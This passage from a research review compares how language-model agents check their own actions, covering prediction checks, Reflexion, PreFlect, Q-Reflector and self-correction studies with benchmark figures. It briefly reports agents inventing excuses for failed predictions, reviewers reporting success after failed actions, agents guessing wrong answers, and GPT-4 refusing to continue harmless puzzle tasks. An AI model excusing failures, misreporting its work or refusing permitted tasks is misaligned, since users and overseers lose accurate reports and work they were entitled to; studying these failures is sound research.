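These results don't establish that the predictions helped. SAMULE also includes a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to write good reflections, using detailed analyses of past failures, and better reflections alone could explain the lead. The paper's ablation varies whether the model is given a correct plan while analysing failures to produce the training data. On a travel-planning benchmark, the pass rate was 18.33% without correct plans, 20% when the model was given them only while studying single attempts, and 15.56% when it was also given them while comparing several attempts at the same task.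 The agent doesn't predict user replies in that benchmark, so the ablation doesn't show whether foresight helps.

A surprising reply is also weak evidence of a mistake. A customer may change their mind or mention a second order even when the agent has done everything correctly. The method depends heavily on which differences between the predicted and actual replies count as significant, and SAMULE leaves that judgment to the model.

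Aryan and Liu (2025), in *Causal Reflection with Language Models*, propose a numerical threshold instead. Their agent has a causal model $C$ that predicts the state $k$ steps after an action, so it can also represent delayed effects. The agent calculates the prediction error

$$\varepsilon = L(\hat{S}_{t+k}, S^{\text{obs}}_{t+k}),$$

where $L$ is a loss function that measures how far the predicted state is from the observed one. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds the threshold, the agent generates hypotheses about the cause, tests them, and updates $C$ with any that pass. The language model's main job is to turn the results into explanations that people can read.

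Aryan and Liu report no experiments and leave learning $C$ from data to future work. They also don't provide a way to measure the distance between two states that the agent knows only through text, and without one the threshold has no clear meaning.

There is also a problem with their formula for choosing a hypothesis $H$:

$$\arg\max_H \left[ P(S^{\text{obs}}_{t+k} \mid H) - P(S^{\text{pred}}_{t+k} \mid C) \right].$$

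The subtracted term doesn't depend on $H$, so the formula selects whichever hypothesis makes the observed result most likely. "The fridge was broken at that moment" explains the reply "Nothing happens" just as well as "I was standing in the wrong place". Unless the later test rules out such hypotheses, the agent can invent an excuse, which the prediction was supposed to prevent.

### InfiGUIAgent, VeriGUI and Q-Reflector: expectations about screens

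Agents that operate phones and computers have a greater need for some kind of check, because a tap that misses its target often produces no error message. The screen stays as it was, or something unexpected opens.

In *InfiGUIAgent*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to reason, act, write what it expects to happen, and judge at the next step whether that happened. A larger model wrote the training examples from recorded sessions. For each expectation, the researchers showed it the current screen and the action but withheld the next screen. If the larger model had seen the next screen, every expectation could have been correct, and the agent might not have learned to handle a mismatch.

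InfiGUIAgent completed 9% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses real Android apps, compared with 7% for another model of about the same size. Liu and colleagues compared the finished agent with other models but not with a version trained without expectations, so it is unknown how much the cycle contributed.

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriGUI, which uses a similar cycle. At step $t$ the agent writes down the effect it expects, and at step $t+1$ it compares that prediction with the screen, so it commits to the prediction in advance. Training also discourages lenient judgements by penalising the model four times as much for reporting success after a failed action as for a false alarm.

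But VeriGUI has only two verdicts, "success" and "no change", and all the failures the researchers simulated for its training left the screen unchanged. An agent could detect such failures by noticing that two screenshots are identical, without predicting anything. A prediction should be most useful when the wrong page opens or the app crashes, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness tests don't cover those failures.

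#### Q-Reflector: conditions written after the event

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, give the checking to a separate model with 8 billion parameters. After each action, it receives the task, the action and its intended purpose, up to five earlier actions, and screenshots from before and after. In a single response, it writes four things:

- a precondition, meaning what had to be true for the action to work
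- a postcondition, meaning the effect the action should have had on the screen
- a rationale that checks both conditions and asks whether the step helps with the task
- a verdict of "Yes" or "No"

The verdict is "Yes" only if the action had its intended effect and was a valid step towards the goal. For example, opening a time picker is a valid step towards setting an alarm, even though the alarm isn't set yet. Asking about the goal should also help with the mix-up between lettuce and tomato, where every prediction comes true but the agent has the wrong object. If the verdict is "No", the acting model gets a short explanation with its next observation.

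The researchers first tested the verdicts on 1,082 AndroidWorld steps that people had checked. Large general models were poor at recognising valid steps. GPT-5.2 rejected 95.10% of the invalid steps but accepted only 51.39% of the valid ones, so an agent that relied on it would often redo valid steps. Q-Reflector rejected 76.12% of the invalid steps and accepted 86.79% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82.16%, compared with 70.33% for GPT-5.2.

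Guo and colleagues then connected Q-Reflector to two phone agents and ran them on 117 tasks from another benchmark, MobileWorld. GUI-Owl's success rate rose from 29.06% to 46.15% (20 more tasks), and MAI-UI's rose from 21.37% to 35.90% (17 more tasks).

These are large gains, but Q-Reflector doesn't strictly predict, because it can see the second screenshot while it writes the postcondition. The prompt tells it to derive the conditions from earlier information and not to revise them to fit the outcome, but nothing enforces this. So the argument that the agent can't adjust its expectation to excuse the result doesn't apply. The stated purpose of the action gives some protection, because a postcondition that contradicted it would look odd, but a purpose such as "open the settings" could fit many different postconditions.

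### What does the prediction add?

An agent can also check its actions without first predicting their results. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 223 failed runs of a desktop agent that reviewed each action by comparing the screens before and after. Incorrect reviews caused 61 of the failures. In 43 of these, the model misread what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the changes correctly but misjudged whether the action had worked.

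Their method, Evidence-First Reflection, therefore identifies what changed on the screen before comparing it with the agent's intended action. A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ. A model that can read images then describes the change in each box and discards noise, such as a clock update. At this stage the model is given only the type of action and its coordinates. In a separate call, it receives the intended action, such as clicking a particular button, and judges whether the evidence shows that the action succeeded.

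Compared with an agent that reviewed its actions in one step, predicting first and checking the prediction raised the average success rate of four models by 5.94 percentage points on 361 Linux tasks from OSWorld-Verified and by 4.95 points on the 154 Windows tasks of WindowsAgentArena. The strongest model on the Linux tasks, Kimi K2.5, improved by a similar amount, from 52.36% to 59.74%.

Ma and colleagues hide the intention at first because a model that knows what should happen may focus on that and overlook what did happen. When they revealed the intended action during the description stage, success with GUI-Owl-32B fell from 44.83% to 43.45%, or by about five tasks. The drop is small, but it suggests a drawback that supporters of prediction rarely discuss. A prediction in the context may prevent the agent from reinterpreting its aim but also make it more likely to misread the screen. A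 designer could avoid this by having one model call describe the changes without access to the prediction and a second call compare that description with the prediction.

A prediction should still add information, because an intention often doesn't specify the expected result. Suppose the agent clicks a button and the wrong page opens. If the judge has only the intention "click the button", it has to work out which page should have opened while looking at the one that did. A prediction would have named the expected page before the click.

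Ma and colleagues didn't test a version with predictions in their ablations, so the best evidence comes from removing part of the expectations from systems that already use them.

| System | What the researchers removed | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct with GPT-4 on household tasks, from Fu and colleagues | The latest prediction, from what the agent can read | 70% | 66% |
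| The method in *As Expected?* | Expectations and the checking of them | 94.78 | 90.30 |
| VeriGUI with 3 billion parameters, from Zhang and colleagues | The training reward for good predictions | 51.1% of failed actions followed by a correct recovery | 48.1% |
| Q-Reflector with GUI-Owl, from Guo and colleagues | The written pre- and postconditions | 46.15% | 41.88% |
| Q-Reflector with MAI-UI, from Guo and colleagues | The written pre- and postconditions | 35.90% | 29.91% |

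All the differences favour the version with expectations, but they are small, and most measure something slightly different from the value of a prediction check.

In the PreAct comparison, the agent writes predictions in both versions, so both should get any benefit from thinking ahead at the moment of acting. The versions differ in whether the agent can read its last prediction when the result arrives. Agents that could read it scored 4 points higher on household tasks, but only 1.4 points higher on Linux tasks and 1 point higher on database tasks. Without readable predictions, PreAct did slightly worse than ReAct on household tasks (66% against 68%) and database tasks (50% against 51.3%), though it did better on Linux tasks. So on two of the three benchmarks, there is no sign that writing predictions alone helped. The readable predictions also include planned responses, however, so part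 of their benefit may come from those plans rather than from comparing the prediction with the result.

The scores in *As Expected?* correspond to 127 and 121 successes out of 134, the size of the usual ALFWorld test, so the agent probably succeeded in six fewer games without expectations. This ablation removes the predictions and the checks together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Both versions of VeriGUI also make predictions, and only the reward differs. The reward measures how closely a prediction's wording resembles a reference description written by GPT-4o, so it depends little on whether the prediction came true.

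The researchers trained two versions of Q-Reflector on the same 880 examples, one of which wrote no conditions. When the reviewer wrote conditions, GUI-Owl completed five more tasks and MAI-UI seven more, so most of Q-Reflector's total gain came from having a trained reviewer at all. The researchers also asked other models to write conditions before judging, without further training. This helped in six of eight combinations of agent and reviewer. In the other two, MAI-UI completed two fewer tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its reviewer and four fewer when it reviewed itself.

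Both versions of Q-Reflector had access to the second screenshot throughout, and neither made a prediction before the result was known. The improvement must therefore come from stating what the action was supposed to achieve. To test whether the timing matters, researchers could have the same model write this postcondition either before or after the second screenshot is available, and compare how often it approves failed actions in each case.

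## Success rates when both are run on the same tasks

In 2024, Fu and colleagues tested prediction and reflection separately and together by running four agents on the same tasks: ReAct, PreAct, and each of these with Reflexion added. The models they used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are obsolete, but the design is still useful because it adds each method to the same basic agent.

The tasks come from AgentBench, a collection of tests for agents. They are 50 ALFWorld household tasks, 144 Linux command-line tasks, and 300 questions that the agent answers by querying a database. The last two columns of the table show gains over the basic agent in percentage points.

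| Tasks and model | Neither | Prediction only | Reflexion only | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, GPT-4 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| Linux, GPT-4 | 37.5% | 43.1% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Database, GPT-4 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Household, GPT-3.5 | 10.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 16.0 | 10.0 |
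| Linux, GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Database, GPT-3.5 | 39.3% | 45.7% | 45.6% | 55.3% | 12.7 | 16.0 |

With GPT-4 on the household tasks, Reflexion and prediction each raise the success rate by 10 points alone, but by only 12 together. Adding prediction to an agent that already uses Reflexion lets it solve one more household task, two more Linux tasks and one more database task. These GPT-4 results suggest that the benefits of the two methods mostly overlap, although Fu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of prediction is independent of Reflexion.

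Some overlap would occur even if the two methods repaired unrelated mistakes, because an agent can rescue each failed task only once. Suppose the basic agent fails $n$ tasks, of which one method rescues $a$ and the other rescues $b$. If the rescues are unrelated, the two methods together should rescue about

$$a + b - \frac{ab}{n}.$$

For the household tasks, $n = 16$ and $a = b = 5$, so the expected number is 8.4 tasks, and the actual number was 6. For the Linux tasks, $n = 90$, $a = 8$ and $b = 16$, so the expected number is 22.6, and the actual number was 18. The two methods therefore seem to fix some of the same failures, though a shortfall of two to five tasks could easily be chance.

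GPT-3.5 had the opposite result on the database questions. It solved 19 more questions with either method alone and 48 more with both. Perhaps a failed trial is easier to criticise when it contains predictions, because they show which query first returned unexpected results. This is a guess, and GPT-4 showed no such effect.

### Reflexion had more to work with

A Reflexion agent learns from its prompt that its attempt was unsuccessful, then tries again. An agent using PreAct alone gets one attempt and isn't told whether it succeeded. Fu and colleagues don't state how many trials Reflexion had, and they didn't test an agent that retried without reflecting, so an unknown part of Reflexion's gain comes from the extra attempts.

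PreAct and Reflexion both solved 39 of 50 household tasks, but PreAct did so on the first attempt, while Reflexion needed at least one retry to reach that number. The tie is therefore more favourable to prediction than it looks. On the database questions, however, GPT-4 gained nothing from prediction and solved 20 more questions with Reflexion. A query can run without errors, return the kind of result the agent predicted, and still answer the wrong question. The benchmark's score is then probably the only sign of a mistake.

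A difference in the household prompts could also favour PreAct. The ReAct prompt instructs the agent to think only when necessary, while the PreAct prompt requires a thought at every turn. Extra thinking alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the gain disappeared when the researchers deleted PreAct's past predictions. In that experiment, PreAct with all its predictions solved 74% of tasks, compared with 78% in the main results for what appears to be the same setup. Such variation is unsurprising with 50 tasks. The household gain from prediction is 10 points, close to the standard error of the difference between two agents (a measure of how much that difference varies by chance), which is about 9 points if the runs are independent.

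To explain the gain, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a correct solution and had it rate the direction of the agent's plan at each step of the household tasks, from −1 to 3. PreAct averaged 2.30 and ReAct 1.91. In a check on 40 decisions, human raters gave exactly the same score as GPT-4 half the time. The ratings suggest that PreAct plans better, but they don't measure how often it detects a mismatch and corrects itself.

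Prediction lowered one of GPT-4's scores, on the lateral thinking puzzles, from 29.0 to 24.9. This score measures how much of the hidden story the agent works out. With GPT-3.5, prediction raised it from 11.0 to 14.1. Fu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's drop to refusals. Many of the stories involve violent deaths, such as that of a boy stabbed by a sharp object hidden in his birthday cake, and GPT-4 was more likely to refuse to continue when its context contained more past predictions. No reply in this game could contradict PreAct's predictions, so the lower score reflects a drawback of the extra text and provides little evidence about prediction checks.

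#### What another trial is worth

The Tau-bench scores given earlier came from agents that had one conversation with each customer. Ge and colleagues also gave Reflexion three trials, which raised its pass rate from about 70% to 82.61% on the retail tasks and from about 49% to 56.00% on the airline tasks. The paper's text reverses the retail result, but its table is clear.

With three trials, Reflexion's lead over ReAct grew from about 5 points to 18 on the retail tasks, and from 2 points to 10 on the airline tasks. ReAct's score didn't change, so it apparently didn't get the extra trials, and some of Reflexion's larger lead must come from retrying.

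The single-conversation version of SAMULE, which predicts the customer's replies, did worse than ordinary Reflexion did with three trials, by about 7 points on the retail tasks and less than 1 point on the airline tasks. With three trials, SAMULE reached 87.83% on retail and 66.00% on airline. So being able to start again safely and learning when it has failed can help an agent more than a better check during the first attempt, though a real customer-service agent usually has neither advantage.

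### PreFlect: criticising the plan before acting

PreFlect has been compared with Reflexion on newer models. Because PreFlect combines plan critique with re-planning, its results are evidence about whether looking for mistakes in advance helps, but they can't show whether prediction checks work.

#### How the list of errors came from past failures

Wang and colleagues had an agent make three attempts at each of 100 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require several steps of reasoning. They kept the 32 that the agent answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the correct and incorrect attempts at each question and wrote 68 diagnoses in total.

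The model merged these diagnoses into four types of error. The researchers removed one, about ineffective search queries, because it concerned individual actions rather than plans. That left the three types described earlier: unverified conditions, unsuitable tools and superficial checks of content.

One question was which character an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* had played in the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed attempt, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* and the Harry Potter series, but it didn't check whether he was in all six films, and he was not. In successful attempts, it identified Michael Gambon, who appeared in all six. This pair of attempts became an example of failing to verify every condition.

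#### What happens during a task

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. A separate agent running on the same model, the reflector, reads the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of earlier actions. It looks for at most two critical errors from the list.
3. If it finds one, it revises the plan with the help of examples in which earlier attempts made or avoided that error.
4. The agent carries out the plan, with a limit of 20 steps for the whole task. If the plan stops working, the agent can request a new one, which also goes through the reflector.

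In one GAIA task, the agent had to explain a symbol on Eva Draconis's website, which was no longer online. After 14 unsuccessful steps, the agent requested a new plan and proposed retrieving the banner image from a web archive. The reflector's feedback was that the agent's tools couldn't retrieve images and that it should read the text of the archived page instead. The page mentioned a glossary of symbols, and the agent found the answer there by step 18.

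The example illustrates both kinds of checking. The critique stopped the agent from following another plan that would have failed. But the agent requested the new plan only because it had reviewed 14 steps of failure, and the reflector also had information about the earlier failures.

#### Results with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers added each method to Smolagents, an open-source agent framework. They tested it on GAIA's 165 public validation questions and on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Self-Refine, another baseline, has a model criticise and rewrite its own output.

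| Agent | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 46.06% | 50.30% | 72% | 76% |
| With Reflexion | 49.70% | 52.73% | 79% | 78% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.70% | 50.91% | 78% | 81% |
| With PreFlect | 58.18% | 59.39% | 83% | 81% |
| PreFlect without the error list | 50.30% | – | – | – |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 51.52% | – | – | – |

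On GAIA, PreFlect solved 14 more tasks than Reflexion with GPT-4.1 and 11 more with Gemini. With GPT-4.1, it cost about 18% more than the base agent. If the GPT-4.1 runs are independent samples, a 95% interval for the difference between PreFlect and Reflexion extends from about 2 percentage points in Reflexion's favour to 19 in PreFlect's. The evidence that PreFlect improves on the base agent is stronger, because it also raised the score of a different agent framework, OWL, from 50.30% to 60.61%.

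With GPT-4.1, PreFlect solved 14 more tasks than Reflexion, including eight more in the easiest group. Wang and colleagues suggest that PreFlect is especially good at complex tasks, because it solved 10 of the 26 hardest tasks and Reflexion solved 5. With Gemini, however, both solved 10 of those 26.

Without the error list, PreFlect solved 83 GAIA tasks, one more than Reflexion. The reflector still criticised every plan and the agent could still re-plan, so criticism in advance had almost no advantage over Reflexion unless the reflector had the list. The list came from comparing past successes and failures, so PreFlect also depends on retrospective reflection, but this is done beforehand and on different tasks.

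Reflexion wasn't given this list, and a fairer test would let it consult the same three errors and examples when writing its critiques. The paper also doesn't specify how many attempts Reflexion had or how it found out that an attempt had failed. All the scores count one final answer per task. If Reflexion wasn't reliably told whether an attempt had failed before it wrote its critiques, it lacked the signal its original results depended on.

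PreFlect's reflector also flagged critical errors in most of the plans it reviewed (74%). About two thirds of these errors were failures to verify a condition. The base agent solved 46% of the tasks without critique, so some of the flagged plans would probably have worked. Such false alarms may do little harm, because adding a verification step to a good plan rarely ruins it.

On SimpleQA, Reflexion made the agent answer more often, including when it was wrong. With GPT-4.1, Reflexion reduced the number of unanswered questions from 12 to 1 but increased wrong answers from 16 to 20. PreFlect left two questions unanswered and got 15 wrong. With Gemini, Reflexion gave 22 wrong answers and PreFlect gave 13. Critiques that lead an agent to try harder may teach it to guess, whereas PreFlect's list prompts it to check. For a user who can't easily verify the answers, the number of wrong answers may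 matter more than the number of correct ones.

### Imagined results combined with past experience

Two other systems use predictions to choose better actions and outperform Reflexion, but both also learn from earlier trials.

#### MENSA

In *MENSA*, Chang, Chandra and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to keep going until the task is complete, so after writing its next action it continues with imagined results and further actions. The agent executes only the first action and uses the rest, called the forecast, to search its memory.

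The memory contains short sequences of actions from earlier episodes, each labelled with the subgoal it achieved. Suppose the agent has to make sugar water and has already put sugar in a cup. It forecasts that it will turn on the sink, pour water into the cup and mix the contents. A classifier finds stored sequences whose subgoals match this forecast, and the agent adds them to its prompt. The agent also retrieves sequences that began in a situation like the current one. It can retrieve useful sequences even when the forecast is inaccurate, and it never compares the forecast with what happens.

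Chang and colleagues tested MENSA on 18 types of ScienceWorld task over five episodes, with learning between episodes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. Skill Set Optimization (SSO) is another method that stores useful sequences of actions, but without forecasts.

| Model and environment | ReAct | Reflexion | SSO | MENSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ScienceWorld | 22.4 | 25.9 | 54.5 | 70.3 |
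| Llama 3 8B, ScienceWorld | 26.7 | 31.9 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ScienceWorld | 29.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, NetHack | 12.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

The NetHack task, from a dungeon game, requires the agent to find a key, unlock a door and cross lava.

Most of MENSA's lead over Reflexion seems to come from its memory. With Llama 3 8B, MENSA scored 41.4 when it retrieved experience by comparing situations without using the forecast, and 45.0 when it also used the forecast. So forecasting added about 3.6 points of the 13.1-point lead, and most of the rest probably came from giving the agent working sequences of actions. Chang and colleagues didn't report this breakdown for GPT-4o mini, where the lead was much larger.

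Two features of the test put Reflexion at a disadvantage. Reflexion works by instructing the model to write a critique, but the Llama and Gemma agents that used it ran on base models, which have no special training in following instructions. This problem doesn't apply to GPT-4o mini. The step limit was also only one and a half times the length of a reference solution, which left little room to explore and favoured an agent that could copy a sequence that had worked before.

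Three-step forecasts worked best, and longer ones lowered the score. Chang and colleagues found that the later steps were often irrelevant and that even accurate ones could distract the model from choosing the right next action.

#### LWM-Planner

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, LWM-Planner, that reviews each finished episode and writes down short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. Before acting, it predicts several possible futures, typically three steps deep with up to four actions at each step, and uses the facts to make those predictions more accurate.

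The agent also uses prediction to check its lessons. It simulates the episode again with a proposed fact in the prompt, and keeps the fact only if its predictions of the next result improve. A Reflexion agent has no comparable test for a critique that attributes the failure to the wrong action. Because the test uses the same episode the fact came from, a fact can pass without being true elsewhere.

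Each agent repeated a task for 300 steps, and its score is the total reward it collected. On three ALFWorld tasks, LWM-Planner scored 21.3, 22.9 and 19.5, while ReAct scored about 12.6 on each and Reflexion about 11. LWM-Planner's 95% intervals extend 8 to 12 points either side of its scores, and all three include ReAct's score.

Lookahead without learned facts did badly. Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through possible actions but learns nothing between episodes, scored 1.0, 2.8 and 5.2 on the same tasks. In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, Tree of Thoughts scored −56.2, close to Reflexion's −61.1. LWM-Planner scored 31.8, and a ReAct agent that had the facts but no lookahead scored 20.2.

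Holt and colleagues conclude that the facts account for most of the gain, and the FrozenLake results support this. The ALFWorld results are less clear, because the ReAct agent with facts did worse than ordinary ReAct on two of the three tasks. In ALFWorld, the facts may have helped only an agent that could plan with them. In either case, the successful agent reviewed earlier episodes before planning ahead.

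### How much does the text of a thought matter?

Most of these experiments measure gains over ReAct or start from a ReAct agent. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) question whether ReAct's thoughts do what researchers assume. The paper is the journal version of the 2024 critique that attributes ReAct's gains to its worked examples rather than its thoughts.

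In one study, researchers changed the worked examples in the ALFWorld prompt and measured the agent's success. In one version, they replaced the task-related thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another, they kept the normal thoughts but took both examples from a different type of household task.

| Model | No thoughts | Normal ReAct thoughts | Placebo thoughts | Normal thoughts, examples from another task type |
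|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0% | 50.7% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 70.0% | 26.7% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Placebo thoughts worked at least as well as real ones for two of the four models, and GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts. But using examples from another type of task severely reduced every model's performance.

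The evidence about the examples is stronger than the evidence about the thoughts. With placebo thoughts, Claude's success rate fell by almost half, and GPT-3.5 Instruct's fell by about 10 points. The GPT-4 and Claude results come from only 60 tasks each.

In another variation, the worked examples included commands that failed, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 26.7% to 60%. When the examples also explained the failures, its success rate was only 36.6%. Claude scored 53.3% with the failed commands and 30% with the explanations added. A model may therefore learn more from seeing what happened than from reading an explanation of why. Similarly, in the code-repair experiment, the raw transcript did at least as well as a written lesson. But the failures here were invented, and an agent reviewing its own failed trial faces a harder problem.

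#### Applying the same test to predictions

If placebo thoughts can work as well as real ones, PreAct may help only because the agent writes more text. In a relevant test, Fu and colleagues combined PreAct with Tree of Thoughts on HotpotQA, then replaced PreAct's predictions with ones saved from other questions. The agent still had the extra text, but its content was wrong.

Each version answered the same 100 questions five times. The ReAct version averaged 64.6% and PreAct averaged 69.4%. Replacing half of PreAct's predictions lowered its average to 66.6%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 64.0%, with individual runs between 55% and 69%. On a set of 1,000 questions, PreAct with its real predictions scored 70.8% and ReAct scored 64.9%.

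The gain therefore seems to depend on the content of the predictions. But the replacement predictions may have misled the agent, which could hide a small benefit from the extra text. HotpotQA mostly tests searching and reading, and no comparable test with replaced predictions exists for PreAct's household results.

### What an even comparison would require

Scores from different papers are a poor substitute for running both methods under the same conditions, because a difference in formatting can apparently change the success rate more than any check does. Bhambri and colleagues got a success rate of zero from GPT-4o on ALFWorld because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the game didn't accept. Kim and colleagues got 85.1% from a ReAct agent with the same model.

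A fair comparison would give every agent the same examples, number of trials and information about failure. It would also include an agent that retries without reflecting and a prediction agent that gets the same retries. PreAct comes closest, but it doesn't include the agent that only retries. ReflAct had a higher success rate on its first attempt than a ReAct agent had with three Reflexion trials, but ReflAct doesn't make predictions.

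The test would also have to be large. If one method solved 70% of tasks and another 75%, researchers comparing only the overall success rates would need about 1,250 tasks per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing results task by task would reduce that number, but ALFWorld's usual test has only 134 games and GAIA's public validation set has 165 questions.

Better models leave even fewer failures to repair on the older benchmarks. GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, solved more than 93% of ALFWorld's games with ReflAct, leaving fewer than ten failures for any further check to repair. Testing on harder tasks would give both methods more mistakes to find and show whether current models still make the kinds of mistake these methods caught in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

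## Can an agent recognise its own mistake without being told?

A Reflexion agent writes its critique after learning that its attempt failed. In many real tasks, nobody tells the agent that it failed. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong order gets no score when the conversation ends, and a coding agent may work on a project without tests. Such agents have to find their mistakes themselves, and sceptics doubt that they can.

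One argument is that a critique comes from the same model that made the error, so it shares that model's blind spots. If the model accepted a false premise while solving a problem, it will probably accept it again while reviewing the solution. On this view, asking the model whether it made a mistake adds no information unless something outside the model supplies it.

The argument can also be put formally. Let $x$ be the task, $y^*$ the right answer and $\hat{y}_1$ the model's first answer. The model produces $\hat{y}_1$ from $x$ and some random sampling, without access to $y^*$, so

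$$I(y^*; \hat{y}_1 \mid x) = 0.$$

In words, the first answer contains no information about the right answer beyond what was already in the task.

But this equation describes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion that $x$ allows. A person who adds up the same column of figures twice may find a mistake the second time, even with no new information. Only experiments can show whether a language model can do the same.

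### The 2023 result

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known evidence for doubting that models can correct their own reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They defined intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to correct its answer without external feedback. In their tests, models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again.

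The results depended on whether the model had to decide for itself when to stop. When the researchers used the reference answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-4's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 had to decide, its accuracy fell to 43% after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the reference answers and fell to 41.8% without them.

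Because the reference answers determined when the model tried again, it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues criticised Reflexion's question-answering results for relying on the same kind of check. They argued that models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, similarly concluded that self-correction works well in tasks with reliable external feedback.

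### People and models revising the same answers

The 2023 experiments didn't include people, so they couldn't show whether a second look without feedback helps anyone. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same three tasks:

- reading 908 film reviews and estimating the rating, from 1 to 10, that the reviewer gave
- matching a selected answer to a maths question with the one of four lines of reasoning that best explains it (709 questions)
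- answering 250 questions about the order and timing of events

On the second pass, each person or model saw the task again with their earlier answer and could keep or change it. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, usually four or five per item.

| Who revised | Film ratings: mean squared error (lower is better) | Maths reasoning: accuracy | Event timing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
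| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on their first-pass scores by 17.8% for film ratings, 6.0% for maths and 4.7% for event timing. No model improved consistently, and every model got worse on film ratings, by 5.1% to 29.2%.

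People had more room to improve on film ratings because their first estimates were worse than any model's. But the three best annotators began with an error of 1.602, about the same as Claude's, and still reduced it to 1.205. Practice may explain some of the human gain, since people get used to the task over many reviews while each model call starts afresh.

Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models on the maths task, with five runs each. After a second look, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 96.78% to 96.36%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.21% to 83.14%. These losses are small, but they provide no evidence that stronger models had learned to benefit from rechecking their answers.

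#### What the model does on the second pass

The researchers describe the second pass as generating a new answer under the influence of the old one, not as correcting errors. To test this, they had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, and repeated the comparison ten times. On the maths task, four of the five models did about as well either way, and Claude did significantly worse when it saw its old answer. On event timing, Claude did significantly better when it saw its old answer, by 1.8 points, although the researchers write in the paper's text that no model improved significantly.

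Reflection produced worse film ratings than answering afresh for all five models. Tao and colleagues suggest that the second pass pulls each model towards its default ratings, which erases details it had picked up from the review. The prompt's wording also contributed, because it required the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may have encouraged needless changes. A different prompt, which allowed changes only after the model had identified a specific error, reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

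Their general explanation is the information argument, that rereading an answer without outside evidence can't reduce uncertainty about the right one. This can't explain why people did better, because people got no outside evidence either. The human results show that a second look could find some of the errors made on these tasks, so the models' failure must come partly from how they review, not only from what information they have.

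#### Some ability to detect errors

On the maths task, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. This suggests they had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful, though part of the difference may arise because answers to hard questions are unstable. On the film-rating task, they changed wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

The researchers then told each model whether its maths answer was correct, without revealing the correct answer. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection. Much of the gain came from models keeping their correct answers, which they now did at least 97% of the time. When told an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the correct one in 41.3% of cases and Llama in 16.8%. Picking at random from the other three options would succeed in 33.3% of cases.

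### Blind spots that come from the conversation format

A model's critique may share its blind spots because the model lacks the knowledge to see the error, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one item, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model pointed out the error in the user's message, but when the same words were in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting them.

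Tsui measured the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

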